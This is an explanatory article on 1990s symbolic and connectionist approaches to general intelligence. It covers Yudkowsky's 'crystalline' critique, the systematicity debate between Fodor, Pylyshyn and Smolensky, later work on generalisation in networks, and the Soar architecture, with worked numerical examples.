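# Crystalline and connectionist designs for general intelligence in the 1990s

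## What "crystalline" and "connectionist" meant

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many domains, including ones a system's designers did not anticipate. In the 1990s, people who wanted to give a computer that ability could draw on two traditions in artificial intelligence (AI). Classical AI, or symbolic AI, applies explicit rules to symbols that stand for things and ideas. A programmer can read a rule and change it. Connectionist AI uses networks of simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells, and stores knowledge in the strengths, or weights, of the connections between them. Training usually sets the weights, and in a large network nobody can say what any single weight means.

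"Crystalline" was mostly Eliezer Yudkowsky's term. He published designs for a self-improving AI on the web from 1998, and used the word to criticize explicit, hand-written components that are readable but break easily. No school of AI adopted the name, and Yudkowsky was just as critical of connectionism.

Around 1990 neither tradition was near general intelligence and few projects aimed at it. The robot builder Rodney Brooks complained that nobody talked any more about replicating the full range of human intelligence. The commercial hope of the 1980s had been the expert system, a program that applied perhaps a few hundred rules to a specialist's job. That market failed at the end of the decade, when a government-funded bubble burst, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. Start-ups lost their backers and research grants became scarcer. *Between the Booms*, in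 the same magazine, reports that attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and fell until around 1999. Meanwhile, interest in neural networks, the main connectionist technique, was reviving, though largely outside the leading AI departments. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams had shown in *Nature* how to train networks with several layers. Marvin Minsky (1990), one of the field's founders, criticized both traditions in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*. He argued that connectionist networks learned a little but showed few signs of becoming smart, while symbolic systems were shrewd from the start but had no common sense.

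### A fact as a rule

A symbol is a token in a program, such as the word "bird", that the programmer uses to stand for something. A rule joins a condition to a conclusion, and whenever the facts in memory match the condition, the program adds the conclusion to them. "Birds fly unless they are penguins" becomes:

IF x is a bird AND x is not a penguin, THEN x flies.

Both parts of the condition hold for a robin, so the program adds that the robin flies. The rule does not apply to a penguin, because the second part fails and every part must hold. Minsky complained that this kind of logic makes no use of near misses, suggestive clues or analogies.

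Symbolic AI researchers hoped their systems would scale, meaning become more capable without a new design, as they added more statements like this one. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two leading figures in symbolic AI, argued that a system with enough structured facts and premises would eventually develop broad intelligence.

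### The same fact as a unit with weights

A connectionist unit adds up evidence and then makes a decision. It multiplies each input by a weight, sums the results, and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold. Let *bird* be 1 for a bird and 0 for anything else, let *penguin* work the same way, and let the unit fire, meaning "this flies", when

2·bird − 3·penguin > 1.

For a robin the sum is 2·1 − 3·0 = 2, which exceeds 1, so the unit fires. A penguin is also a bird, so its sum is 2·1 − 3·1 = −1, and the unit does not fire. For a trout the sum is 0, so the unit does not fire either.

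A unit this small is just the rule in another notation. Anyone can read the 2 as "being a bird counts in favour of flying" and the −3 as "being a penguin more than cancels that". So using weights does not by itself make a system unreadable.

A person chose the weights 2 and −3, but connectionists normally set weights by training, and the standard method is gradient descent. The training program starts with arbitrary weights, presents an example, and compares the output with the right answer. It then uses calculus to find whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. This doesn't work with a hard threshold, because a small change in a weight usually leaves the output unchanged. Connectionists therefore replace the threshold with a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1, here 1/(1 + e^−(s − 1)), where s is the weighted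 sum.

Both weights start at 0. For a robin, the output is 0.27 and should be 1, a shortfall of 0.73. With the usual error measure for yes-or-no answers and a step size of 1, each weight changes by the shortfall times its input. The bird weight rises to 0.73, and the penguin weight stays at 0 because its input was 0. For a penguin, the output is then 0.43 and should be 0, so both weights drop by 0.43, leaving the bird weight at 0.30 and the penguin weight at −0.43. Both weights have the right sign after these two examples, and further rounds of training widen the gap between them.

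In a network with intermediate layers, an input reaches the output along many paths, so it is much harder to tell which weight caused an error. Backpropagation, the method described in the 1986 *Nature* article, solves this by working the error backwards from the output, layer by layer.

### Spreading the ideas over shared units

Instead of giving "bird" its own unit, a designer can use a distributed representation, in which each idea is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in several ideas. For example, with three units A, B and C, "bird" could be the pattern 1, 1, 2, and "penguin" could add the pattern 1, 2, 1. A robin then produces 1, 1, 2, while a penguin activates both patterns and produces their sum, 2, 3, 3. An output unit reads A, B and C with the weights 1, −3 and 2, and fires above 1 as before.

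The robin's sum is 1 − 3 + 4 = 2 and the penguin's is 2 − 9 + 6 = −1, the same sums as the simple unit gives. The −3 on B cannot mean "penguins do not fly", since B is active for every bird. An output unit with the weights −2, −2 and 3 also gives these two sums, so the weight on A can be positive in one network and negative in another while both produce the same outputs for robins and penguins.

Editing goes wrong for the same reason. Suppose someone tries to strengthen the penguin exception by lowering the weight on B from −3 to −4. The penguin's sum falls to −4, but the robin's sum also falls, from 2 to 1. That no longer exceeds the threshold, so the network now treats robins as flightless. To prevent this, the editor would also have to raise the weight on A from 1 to 2.

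A person who knows the patterns for "bird" and "penguin" can still recover the original 2 and −3 by multiplying the patterns by the weights, which takes a minute with three units. But in a large trained network, nobody has a list of the patterns or knows in advance which ideas the training has produced.

### Adding the ostrich

Excluding ostriches from the rule takes one more condition, "AND x is not an ostrich", and leaves the conclusions about robins and penguins unchanged. The simple unit is nearly as easy to change, by adding an input for *ostrich* with a weight of −3.

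The three-unit network represents the ostrich with A, B and C, the same units it uses for everything else. If "ostrich" adds the pattern 2, 1, 1, an actual ostrich produces 3, 2, 3.

| Animal | Activity of A, B, C | Sum with weights 1, −3, 2 | Sum with weights −2, −2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1, 1, 2 | 2 (flies) | 2 (flies) |
| Penguin | 2, 3, 3 | −1 (does not fly) | −1 (does not fly) |
| Ostrich | 3, 2, 3 | 3 (flies, wrongly) | −1 (does not fly) |

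The two sets of weights that gave the same answers for robins and penguins give different answers for ostriches. Moving from the wrong set to the right one changes all three weights, and no single change represents the exception for ostriches.

Training can find weights that work, but the trainer has to choose the examples carefully. If the trainer presents only ostriches, gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the ostrich's activity, 3 : 2 : 3. By the time the ostrich's sum has fallen from 3 to 1, the robin's has fallen from 2 to 1, and the network classifies both birds as flightless. The trainer therefore has to keep robins and penguins in the training set while the network learns about the ostrich.

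The rule fails on an emu, which is new to both systems, though it has looked better in every respect until now. Suppose the emu's activity is 3, 2, 3.2, close to the ostrich's. With the corrected weights its sum is −0.4, so the network correctly classifies it as flightless. The rule wrongly implies that the emu flies, because it is a bird other than a penguin or an ostrich. Critics of symbolic AI called such rules "brittle" because they fail abruptly on cases the designers did not foresee.

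The network's success depends on the emu's pattern lying near the ostrich's. A bustard is also a heavy, long-legged ground bird, but it can fly. If its pattern lay near the ostrich's too, the network would wrongly conclude that it can't. Minsky argued more generally, against connectionists who wanted networks with as little built-in structure as possible, that even a seemingly neutral architecture contains an assumption about which things are similar.

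A rule-writer handles the emu by adding another exception, then adds more for chicks, caged birds and birds with broken wings. Minsky thought rule-based systems were attractive because the programmer could fix each failure by adding a rule. This works well at first, but as the rules accumulate, each new one becomes more likely to interact with the others in unexpected ways. The programmer can instead have the system pick the closest rule when none fits exactly, but then somebody has to define "closest", which brings back the problem of similarity.

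### Where the word "crystalline" comes from

Most researchers called AI built on rules and symbols "symbolic" or "classical". The word "crystalline" appears in "Coding a Transhuman AI", Yudkowsky's web document on how to build a seed AI, a program that starts modest but can understand and rewrite its own code. Yudkowsky (1998) announced a half-finished first version on 7 September 1998 in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, and a second version followed in May 2000. In April 2001, Jim Fehlinger (2001) posted dozens of extracts from version 2.2 to a mailing list in *Contextualizing seed-AI proposals*, trying to work out which side Yudkowsky was on. Four of the extracts contain the word "crystalline".

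Two of the extracts concern classical AI. In one, Yudkowsky says that many classical programs lack even fuzzy logic (which lets a statement be partly true), and that this gives their workings "an even more crystalline feeling". The other is a warning that demanding code people can read directly tends to produce "fragile, crystalline, simplistic code". A third extract uses "crystalline" to describe the parts of EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program that modified its own rules of thumb. The last is about Yudkowsky's own design, in which self-improvement was meant to take the AI from a "crystalline, programmer-implemented skeleton" to rich and flexible thoughts.

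In Yudkowsky's account, crystalline code lacked flexibility, mutability and, above all, the richness that comes from learning a concept, so "crystalline" was not a synonym for "symbolic". This lack was a defect in a finished mind, but a seed AI would have to start with it. When Fehlinger objected that the design seemed too static, Yudkowsky (2001) replied in *Re: Contextualizing seed-AI proposals* that it had four layers of behaviour above the code and "ain't exactly crystalline either".

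Yudkowsky, who criticized crystalline code, also opposed leaving everything to training. *Classical AI vs. connectionism* (Yudkowsky, 1998) defined classical AI as the idea that symbols are the basic units of computation and that high-level rules of thought manipulate them. It defined connectionism as the idea that nobody can program intelligence explicitly and that "it has to be caught in a neural net". Yudkowsky called both ideas "flat wrong" and said that thought had to be programmed by hand, with a great deal of hard work. These are an opponent's definitions, and many people in either camp would have wanted softer ones. Still, the division into two camps fits Yudkowsky badly, because he insisted on writing a mind by hand but thought the existing hand-written programs were hopelessly thin.

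The metaphor could also be favorable. Minsky had argued in 1990 that an opaque, distributed system's learning would eventually slow down, and that it would fail at problems beyond a certain complexity, unless it could "crystallize its knowledge into lucid representations" of its new concepts.

Minsky's title pairs "symbolic vs. connectionist" with "neat vs. scruffy", two distinctions that are easy to confuse. A neat researcher looks for a clean, unified theory, preferably one that allows proofs. A scruffy researcher expects intelligence to need many different mechanisms and is willing to combine them. Symbolic systems can be neat, like formal logic, or scruffy, like a large collection of rules of thumb. A uniform neural network is rather neat, since mathematically it is only a mapping from one list of numbers to another. Minsky criticized both the symbolic and connectionist camps for trying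 to explain intelligence the way physics explains matter, from as few assumptions as possible.

### Four properties that come apart

The usual picture of the two traditions combines four contrasts, but a system could be crystalline in some of them and connectionist in others. An expert system of the 1980s was explicit, written by people, legible and rigid, while a network trained by backpropagation was distributed, learned, opaque and comparatively flexible. Because these typical examples differed in all four ways at once, people naturally talked as though a designer made one choice rather than four.

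A system is **explicit rather than distributed** to the extent that each idea is stored in its own place. The unit with the weights 2 and −3 is fully explicit, even though it is connectionist. Only the version with A, B and C is distributed.

Whether a system is **written or learned** depends on where its contents came from. The weights 1, −3 and 2 are the solution of two simple equations, so that network is distributed but written by hand. A system can also learn without a neural network. From the 1970s, Fred Jelinek's group at IBM built speech recognisers that guessed the next word from the probability that one English word follows another. The group estimated those probabilities from a huge body of text, including 100 million words of legal documents from IBM's antitrust defence. By about 1992, according to Communications of the ACM, such statistical methods had displaced hand-written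 rules in mainstream language processing, while neural networks were still a minority interest.

A system is **legible** if a person, or the program itself, can read a part, say what it does and change it deliberately; otherwise it is **opaque**. Explicit symbols make a system less legible than they appear to, because much of the legibility of symbolic AI was in the labels, which were there for the programmer. The program that applies the bird rule does not use the meaning of "bird" and would run identically if the token were G0025. Yudkowsky (2002) used this point to criticize classical AI in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, arguing that if all the tokens in such a program were given random names, nobody could work out whether G0025 used to mean "hamburger" or "chair". Minsky noted that a program can also become opaque by rewriting a logical expression into a standard form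 that is convenient for computation but whose individual terms no longer mean anything.

**Rigid or flexible** is the hardest of the four to pin down, because a system can be flexible about one thing and rigid about another. Trained networks coped well with noisy or incomplete inputs, but each could do only the task it had learned. A different task would generally require a complete change of weights, whereas an ordinary computer needs only a new program. A system could also be flexible about evidence without being opaque. Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks, which he set out in a 1988 book, connect beliefs by probabilities and revise them as observations arrive, so they handle uncertainty that a strict rule could not. In Pearl's conception, human experts defined the relationships, and the system could justify a conclusion by showing the chain of links behind it.

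## Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that networks cannot explain structured thought

Adding patterns together loses their order. This does no harm when a network represents a penguin by adding the pattern for "penguin" to the pattern for "bird", but in a sentence the order matters. If a network stores John as the pattern (1, 2) and Mary as (3, 1), then "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" both add up to (4, 3) plus the pattern for loving, so the sum doesn't show who loves whom.

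In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made the best-known argument that connectionism has a deep problem explaining structured thought. They argued that the mind cannot be a connectionist network, except perhaps at the level of its hardware. They were writing about human minds, but the argument mattered to anyone designing an artificial one, because if thinking requires structured symbols, a network that thinks must contain them too.

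### Representations with parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn defined a Classical system by two properties. First, its complex representations have parts that are themselves representations, and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and how they fit together. Second, its operations depend on that structure. For example, an operation might take anything of the form "P and Q" and produce P, however complex P is.

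Their simplest illustration compares two machines that infer A from "A and B". The Classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and when "A and B" appears there, it copies out the first part of the expression. The connectionist machine has one node labelled "A and B" and another labelled "A", and activity in the first node excites the second. The first node's label contains an A, but the node itself does not. The network would run the same way without the labels. If a single unstructured token replaced "A and B" on the tape, the Classical machine would have no first part to copy.

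Distributed representation doesn't remove this difference. A pattern over many units has physical parts, but those parts need not represent the things the thought is about. Fodor and Pylyshyn considered Hinton's proposal to use features that combine a person with a role, such as "John-agent" for John as the one who acts. If such features are basic, "John-agent" is no more related to "John-patient" than to "has a handle", and a network could have "John-agent" without "John-patient".

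A machine can be "Classical" under this definition even if its program is wired permanently into the hardware and its memory contains no explicit rules, as long as the data it works on have the right structure. The dispute was therefore narrower than the general quarrel between hand-written rules and training.

### The argument in steps

The argument turns on what its authors called systematicity, the fact that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain others. With Mary in place of the unnamed girl in their example, it goes:

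1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. The same holds for a vast range of other thoughts, so it is no coincidence, and a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. A symbol system explains it. The two thoughts have the same parts and the same kind of arrangement, so a system that can build one can build the other.
4. Connectionist architecture does not explain it. A network can have a node or pattern for the first thought and none for the second.
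5. A designer can give a network representations with parts, and operations that respond to those parts. But the network then merely implements a symbol system, as a computer's circuits implement a program.
6. So connectionism either fails as a theory of thought or describes the machinery on which a symbol system runs.

To support the first step, Fodor and Pylyshyn compared knowing a language with memorizing a phrase book. A tourist can learn from a phrase book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. A native speaker who can say one can always say the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that animals were systematic too. They thought it would be very odd to find an animal that could learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle, but could never learn to pick the one where the triangle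 is larger. They offered this as a bet rather than an experimental result.

Fodor and Pylyshyn chose systematicity because connectionists had rejected an older argument, from productivity. People seem able to understand an unlimited number of sentences, which a finite mind could do only by building them out of parts. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, the leading connectionists, replied that people are in fact bad at nested sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed limited memory and pointed out that people easily follow the long chain of clauses in "the house that Jack built". The systematicity argument avoids this dispute because it relies only on pairs of short sentences.

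The obvious reply to step 4 is to train the network on both sentences. That would work, but the training data would then explain why the network can handle both, since somebody could have trained the same network on only one. A VAX, a common computer of the time, illustrates step 5. It is physically a network of elements that switch when their input crosses a threshold, but nobody concludes that its programs work by spreading activation.

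### Smolensky's tensor products

Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote in 1988 that there were no serious proposals for giving connectionist representations constituent structure. Paul Smolensky proposed a way to do so in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), work that began as a response to their criticism. He agreed that networks needed the power of symbols, and expected them to remain limited to simple tasks without it. But he argued that a network that only implemented a symbolic program would be "just as brittle" as the original, even if it ran faster and tolerated hardware faults better. He wanted networks to represent structured data and still process it in the connectionist way, by satisfying many soft constraints at once.

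The method divides a structure into roles and fillers. In "John loves Mary", the roles are agent, for whoever does the loving, and patient, for whoever receives it. The fillers are John and Mary. Each role and each filler has its own pattern of activity. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in the filler's pattern by every number in the role's pattern. The resulting grid is called a tensor product. The network then adds up the grids for all the bindings.

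The agent role is (1, 0) and the patient role is (0, 1). John is still (1, 2) and Mary is still (3, 1). The verb is the same in both sentences, so the example can leave it out.

| | John as agent | Mary as patient | Sum, "John loves Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 1, 0 | 0, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Second row | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 2, 1 |

"Mary loves John" gives a different grid, with the rows 3, 1 and 1, 2. To find the agent of "John loves Mary", the network multiplies each row of the sum by the agent's pattern, entry by entry, and adds the products. The first row gives 1·1 + 3·0 = 1 and the second gives 2·1 + 1·0 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), the pattern for John. Using the patient's pattern instead gives (3, 1), the pattern for Mary.

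The representations of John as agent and John as patient are related here, unlike in Hinton's scheme, because both are products of the pattern (1, 2). The same binding units can also combine any filler with any role. A network that can build the grid for "John loves Mary" therefore has everything required to build the one for "Mary loves John".

Recovery is this simple only when the role patterns are at right angles to each other. Smolensky worked out the error for other cases. If the patient role were (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with the agent role, retrieving the agent would return John plus 0.6 of Mary, or (2.8, 2.6). The network can correct this by using a different retrieval pattern, here (1, −0.75), which cancels Mary's contribution and returns John exactly. A correcting pattern exists as long as no role's pattern is a weighted sum of the others. This condition fails when a structure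 has more roles than the network has role units, and the roles start to interfere with one another. Smolensky counted this gradual decline as an advantage over a memory with a fixed number of slots, which cannot hold any items beyond that number.

Nested sentences need more units. In "Bill knows that John loves Mary", "John loves Mary" fills a role in a larger sentence, so the network multiplies each of the clause's four numbers by each of the role's two, which makes eight. In general, if a filler's pattern has *f* numbers and a role's has *r*, material *d* levels deep needs *f* × *r*^*d* units.

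| Sentence | Depth of "John" and "Mary" | Units if f = 2, r = 2 | Units if f = 100, r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | 1 | 4 | 1,000 |
| Bill knows that John loves Mary | 2 | 8 | 10,000 |
| Ann says that Bill knows that John loves Mary | 3 | 16 | 100,000 |

A symbol system would need only a few more symbols for each extra clause. Smolensky listed the "potentially prohibitive growth" in the number of units among the method's limitations, and called for an analysis of what happens when some units are discarded. Rumelhart and McClelland had already discarded units in a network that learned English past tenses. Smolensky showed that its representation was a tensor product with many units missing.

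### Fodor and McLaughlin's rejoinder

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, a rejoinder first published in 1990, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) denied that tensor products had the right kind of parts. By their definition, one expression is a Classical constituent of another "only if the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened", where "tokened" means physically present. Anyone who writes "John loves Mary" has also written "John", but a network can hold the grid for the sentence without holding the pattern for John. They accused Smolensky of confusing a representation that has structure with one that merely represents structure. They added that parts that aren't present can't cause anything, so no process in the network could respond to them.

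This objection applies poorly to the grid for "John loves Mary" in the table above, because each role has its own unit and John's pattern therefore appears in the first column. The objection applies properly when the roles are distributed as well. If the agent role is (1, 1) and the patient role is (−1, 1), the grid for "John loves Mary" has the rows −2, 4 and 1, 3, and neither John's pattern nor Mary's appears in any row or column. The network can still recover John's pattern, (1, 2), by adding up each row and halving the result, but Fodor and McLaughlin were right that John is not tokened until it does so.

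Their causal claim is weaker, because a process can respond to the structure of a sentence whose parts are not physically present. To turn "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John", the network only has to reverse the signs in the first column, which gives the rows 2, 4 and −1, 3. This is the same grid the method builds for "Mary loves John" from scratch. The same sign change swaps agent and patient whatever the two fillers are, and the network never has to extract either of them. Smolensky proved similar results for nested structures, showing that a linear operation on the grid can pick out either branch of a tree.

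In *Language of Thought* (1997), the philosopher Murat Aydede pointed out that Fodor and McLaughlin had hardly argued for the causal claim. They seemed to find it obvious that a process could respond to parts only if the parts were present. Aydede considered this an open empirical question, and noted that David Chalmers claimed to have refuted Fodor and McLaughlin with a working network.

But Aydede did not think a success would help connectionists escape the dilemma. A network whose representations have parts, and whose operations respond to those parts, meets the 1988 definition of a Classical system. How it stores the parts is a detail of implementation. The philosopher Tim van Gelder thought this detail was the most informative contrast between the two approaches. He and Aydede disagreed more about what to call such a network than about how it works. The difference in storage still matters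 to a designer who wants a legible system, since nobody can identify John in a distributed grid without knowing the role patterns.

*Connectionist Languages of Thought* concluded that the 1988 argument fails, but that the counterexamples connectionists had offered do not refute its conclusion. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether the networks built since 1988 had met the challenge. In 1997, Fodor renewed the attack in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, after Smolensky announced that the problem was solved in principle. Smolensky later said that the exchange ended with neither side persuaded, according to the blog post *Classicism, Connectionistm, and The Harmonic Mind*.

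### Minsky's objection to both camps

Minsky argued in 1990 that asking which of the two approaches was best was "simply a wrong question". He thought symbolic researchers cared so much about consistency and proof that their systems could not use exceptions or approximate knowledge, while the connectionists' preference for minimal structure left their networks too uniform to reason.

Minsky largely agreed with Fodor and Pylyshyn about what the networks of the time could not do, such as parse sentences and handle nested structures, but he blamed the lack of an architecture that could maintain a short-term memory. Connectionists boasted of massive parallelism, yet their networks could hardly do more than one thing at a time above the level of simple association. Symbolic programs were good at systematic search and at managing subgoals, but bad at problems that depend on many weak interactions,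 such as recognizing patterns or retrieving relevant knowledge.

Minsky's remedy was to use several representations at once. On hearing "Mary gave Jack the book", a person unconsciously forms a picture of the scene, a sense of how handing something over feels, and a script of what usually happens when people give things. The person also represents who plays which role, what Mary's and Jack's motives might be, and what to expect next. The systematicity debate is about only one item in this list, the roles. If the mind gets stuck using one representation, it can switch to another, whereas a system with a single representation cannot recover. Using several representations requires additional mechanisms to coordinate them and decide which to use.

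Minsky named and roughly sketched this machinery but reported no working system in the essay, so this was a proposal for a research programme. It also leaves the original problem unsolved. However many representations a mind has, at least one of them must distinguish "Mary gave Jack the book" from "Jack gave Mary the book". But Minsky dropped the assumption that every part of the mind has to work this way, as did the designers of hybrid systems such as Webmind.

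### Testing whether networks generalize by structure

An experimenter can check whether a trained network is systematic by teaching it some combinations of words and testing it on others. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni did this in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). They generated about 20,000 commands such as "jump twice and walk left", each paired with the correct sequence of actions. They used recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and carry a memory forward. After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right.

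Lake and Baroni then changed the split so that "jump" appeared in training only as a command on its own, while the other verbs appeared in all their combinations. A person who knows what "walk twice" and "jump" mean can work out "jump twice", but the best network got 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. When Lake and Baroni instead held back the combinations of "turn left", accuracy was about 90%, probably because many other training commands already included the action of turning left. On commands that called for longer action sequences than any in training, the best network got about 21% right. Step 4 would lead one to expect results like these, since the networks could score nearly 100% on the earlier split without having learned that any verb can go wherever another verb can.

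In 2023 Lake and Baroni got a very different result with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, published in *Nature*, they first tested 25 people on a small invented language in which some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations, such as repeating a circle three times. After studying a few examples, people interpreted new combinations correctly about 81% of the time. Lake and Baroni trained the transformer on many such puzzles, each with a different invented grammar, so that it could do well only by inferring the meanings from the examples and recombining them. Given a new grammar, with its weights fixed, it scored about 82% and made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people.

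A network trained this way also solved the "jump" problem, with an error rate below 1%, but it still failed on action sequences longer than those in its training. The objection that no child practises on thousands of artificial languages concerns the amount of training rather than structure, which was the subject of the 1988 argument.

Philipp Mondorf and colleagues applied Lake and Baroni's method to shapes in *Compositional-ARC* (2025). They showed models examples of simple transformations, such as shifting or rotating a figure, and tested them on combinations the models had not seen. A network with only 5.7 million weights, trained this way, clearly outperformed the large language models GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Much stronger language models have replaced those three, so the comparison is little evidence of what current ones can do. But it shows that a small network with suitable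 training could be more systematic on this task than a vastly larger one without it.

Another 2025 study bears more directly on Smolensky's problem of binding values to roles. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Yiwei Wu, Atticus Geiger and Raphaël Millière gave a transformer short programs that set one variable to a number, a second variable to the first, and so on. To find a given variable's value, the network had to follow a chain of up to four steps while ignoring other chains. Early in training it gave random numbers as answers, then it used a shortcut that favoured assignments near the start of the program, and finally it learned to follow the chains. By altering the network's internal activity and watching the effects, the researchers found that it had learned, through training alone, to use that activity as a memory with addresses, much as a conventional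 computer does.

### What an architecture guarantees

The 1988 argument no longer holds as a claim about what networks can do. Work on tensor products showed that a network can in principle represent and transform structured data, and trained transformers have since learned to do it. A defender can still say that those transformers merely implement a symbol system. But if training can produce the implementation without anyone writing the symbols, that is no longer much of a criticism for someone who wants to build an intelligent machine.

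The claim about what an architecture guarantees has held up better. Fodor and McLaughlin insisted that connectionists had to explain why thought must be systematic, as well as how it can be. Wu, Geiger and Millière's transformer had the same architecture whether it relied on the shortcut or followed the chains, so the architecture alone did not make it systematic. Lake and Baroni's network could recombine familiar words but still failed on longer sequences.

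Symbol systems don't guarantee systematicity either. Fodor and Pylyshyn derived it from a grammar in which any noun phrase can come before or after the verb. A programmer could instead write a grammar with separate categories for subjects and objects, and put John only in the first and Mary only in the second. This system would still be fully Classical, because its representations would have parts and its operations would respond to them, but it could represent "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John". In a footnote, Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence from Steven Pinker that children never treat subject and object phrases differently in this way, but having representations with parts doesn't explain why they don't.

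Both sides therefore need an extra assumption. The symbol system needs categories general enough to let John and Mary change places, and the network needs a binding mechanism, whether a designer builds it in or training produces it. In the 1990s the first requirement was far easier to meet, because a programmer could write one general rule, while a connectionist had to accept the rapid growth in the number of units that Smolensky's method required or hope that training would find something better.

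## Soar and Cyc: general intelligence from written rules

A programmer can take just a minute to write the rule that lets John and Mary change places. A general intelligence would need a vast number of rules and some way of deciding which to use, and the designers of two long-running projects, Soar and Cyc, disagreed about which was the hard part. Soar's designers thought it was deciding, and that the right fixed machinery for making choices and learning from them would suffice for any task. Douglas Lenat, who started Cyc in 1984, thought it was the rules. In his view, programmers already understood the machinery well enough, and programs failed because they lacked knowledge, above all the common sense that everybody has and nobody writes down. In 1991 Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, hypothesised that intelligent behaviour requires no sophisticated control structure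 that is still unknown.

### One decision in Soar

John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom built the first version of Soar in 1982 to explore what general intelligence requires, according to *Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019). Soar is a cognitive architecture, meaning a set of memories and processes that stays the same from task to task while the knowledge in it changes.

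In the 1990s, Soar kept all its long-term knowledge as IF–THEN rules. Its working memory described the current situation in statements, each made of an object, an attribute and a value, such as "small jug, contents, 3 litres". It could hold any number of these statements, as *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) points out.

Many rule-based programs used a fixed formula to pick one matching rule at a time and then carried it out. In Soar, every matching rule fires until no more can. But a rule can only add conclusions and suggest a step, called an operator. Only operators can modify what is already in working memory, as *Score* (2023) explains. Other rules can add preferences among the suggested operators, for example that pouring is better than emptying. Soar then selects one operator, applies it and starts the next cycle.

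*NL2GenSym* (2025) illustrates this decision cycle with the water-jug puzzle. In one version, there are two unmarked jugs, which hold 5 litres and 3 litres when full, and the goal is to have exactly 1 litre in the smaller one. Suppose each jug now contains 3 litres.

1. **Rules fire.** They suggest every possible step: fill the large jug, empty the large jug, empty the small jug, or pour from the small jug into the large one.
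2. **An impasse arises.** No rule prefers any of the four steps to the others, so Soar cannot choose.
3. **Soar creates a subgoal.** The subgoal is to break the tie, and Soar pursues it with the same decision cycle, using a temporary description of the problem called a substate. Here it tries each step on a copy of the situation. The first three leave 3, 3 and 0 litres in the small jug. Pouring moves 2 litres, which is all the large jug has room for, and leaves 1.
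4. **The subgoal produces a result.** The result is a preference for pouring. Soar deletes the substate and pours.

Besides ties, *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) lists impasses caused by conflicting preferences, the rejection of a candidate and the lack of any candidate. If an impasse arises in a substate, Soar creates another substate below it.

Soar then learns from the episode by "chunking". It traces which facts, among those in working memory before the impasse, led to the result, and makes them the conditions of a new rule:

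IF the goal is 1 litre in jug x AND x contains 3 litres AND jug y has room for 2 litres AND pouring x into y is a suggested step, THEN prefer that step.

The next time this situation comes up, the new rule fires in the first step and there is no tie. The rule also covers new cases. If working memory already listed how much room each jug had, the size of the large jug played no part in the result, so the rule works equally well with a 9-litre jug that holds 7. But the rule contains the literal numbers 3, 2 and 1, so it does not help get 1 litre from a jug that holds 4 when the other has room for 3, although the idea is the same.

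*Memory As A Monadic Control Construct In Problem-Solving* reports Newell's hypothesis that "all long-term learning occurs by chunking". The hypothesis had some experimental support. An impasse can arise over which step to take, how to carry one out, or what steps there are, and in experiments Soar acquired rules of all these kinds without being told when or what to learn. If every gap in its knowledge led to an impasse, and every solution became a rule, Soar would keep improving at whatever tasks people gave it.

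However, chunking can only store what the system has worked out. Soar already had all the rules about pouring, so the new one saved time without adding any fact about jugs. *Memory As A Monadic Control Construct In Problem-Solving* describes chunking as a kind of permanent caching, which means keeping an answer to avoid computing it again. Soar couldn't learn through chunking that ostriches can't fly, unless that followed from rules it already had or information came in from outside.

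### Learned rules that slow the system down

Each new rule saves Soar some searching, but Soar must then keep checking that rule against working memory. If the checking takes longer than the searching it saves, learning slows the program down. Good matching algorithms spend little time on most idle rules. The worst slowdowns came from individual rules that took very long to match, which Soar's developers called "expensive chunks".

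Suppose Soar finds a route across a town and stores it as a rule: IF a road leads from here to *a*, and a road leads from *a* to *b*, and so on for ten roads, and the last one ends at the station, THEN take the road to *a*. If every junction has three roads leading out of it, there are 3^10 = 59,049 possible chains of ten roads, and the matcher may have to check them all. The original search could have examined only a few dozen junctions, because other rules directed it towards the station. The chunk's conditions don't include those rules, so they don't limit which chains the matcher checks.

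One remedy was to restrict working memory's descriptions so that each attribute of an object has only one value. A junction would then have one north road and one east road instead of a list of roads. Each condition could match in at most one way, so checking the rule would take ten steps. But the rule would apply to only one sequence of directions, and Soar would need to learn a separate rule for every other sequence. The designers had difficulty making learned rules both general and quick to check. This was a problem for an architecture that was supposed to scale by learning, because general rules would have made the learning worthwhile.

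### TacAir-Soar

The best-known demonstration of Soar in the 1990s relied mainly on rules that people had written. TacAir-Soar, a program with several thousand rules, flew simulated military aircraft. In October 1997 it flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in Synthetic Theater of War, a continuous 48-hour training exercise, for a total of several hundred missions.

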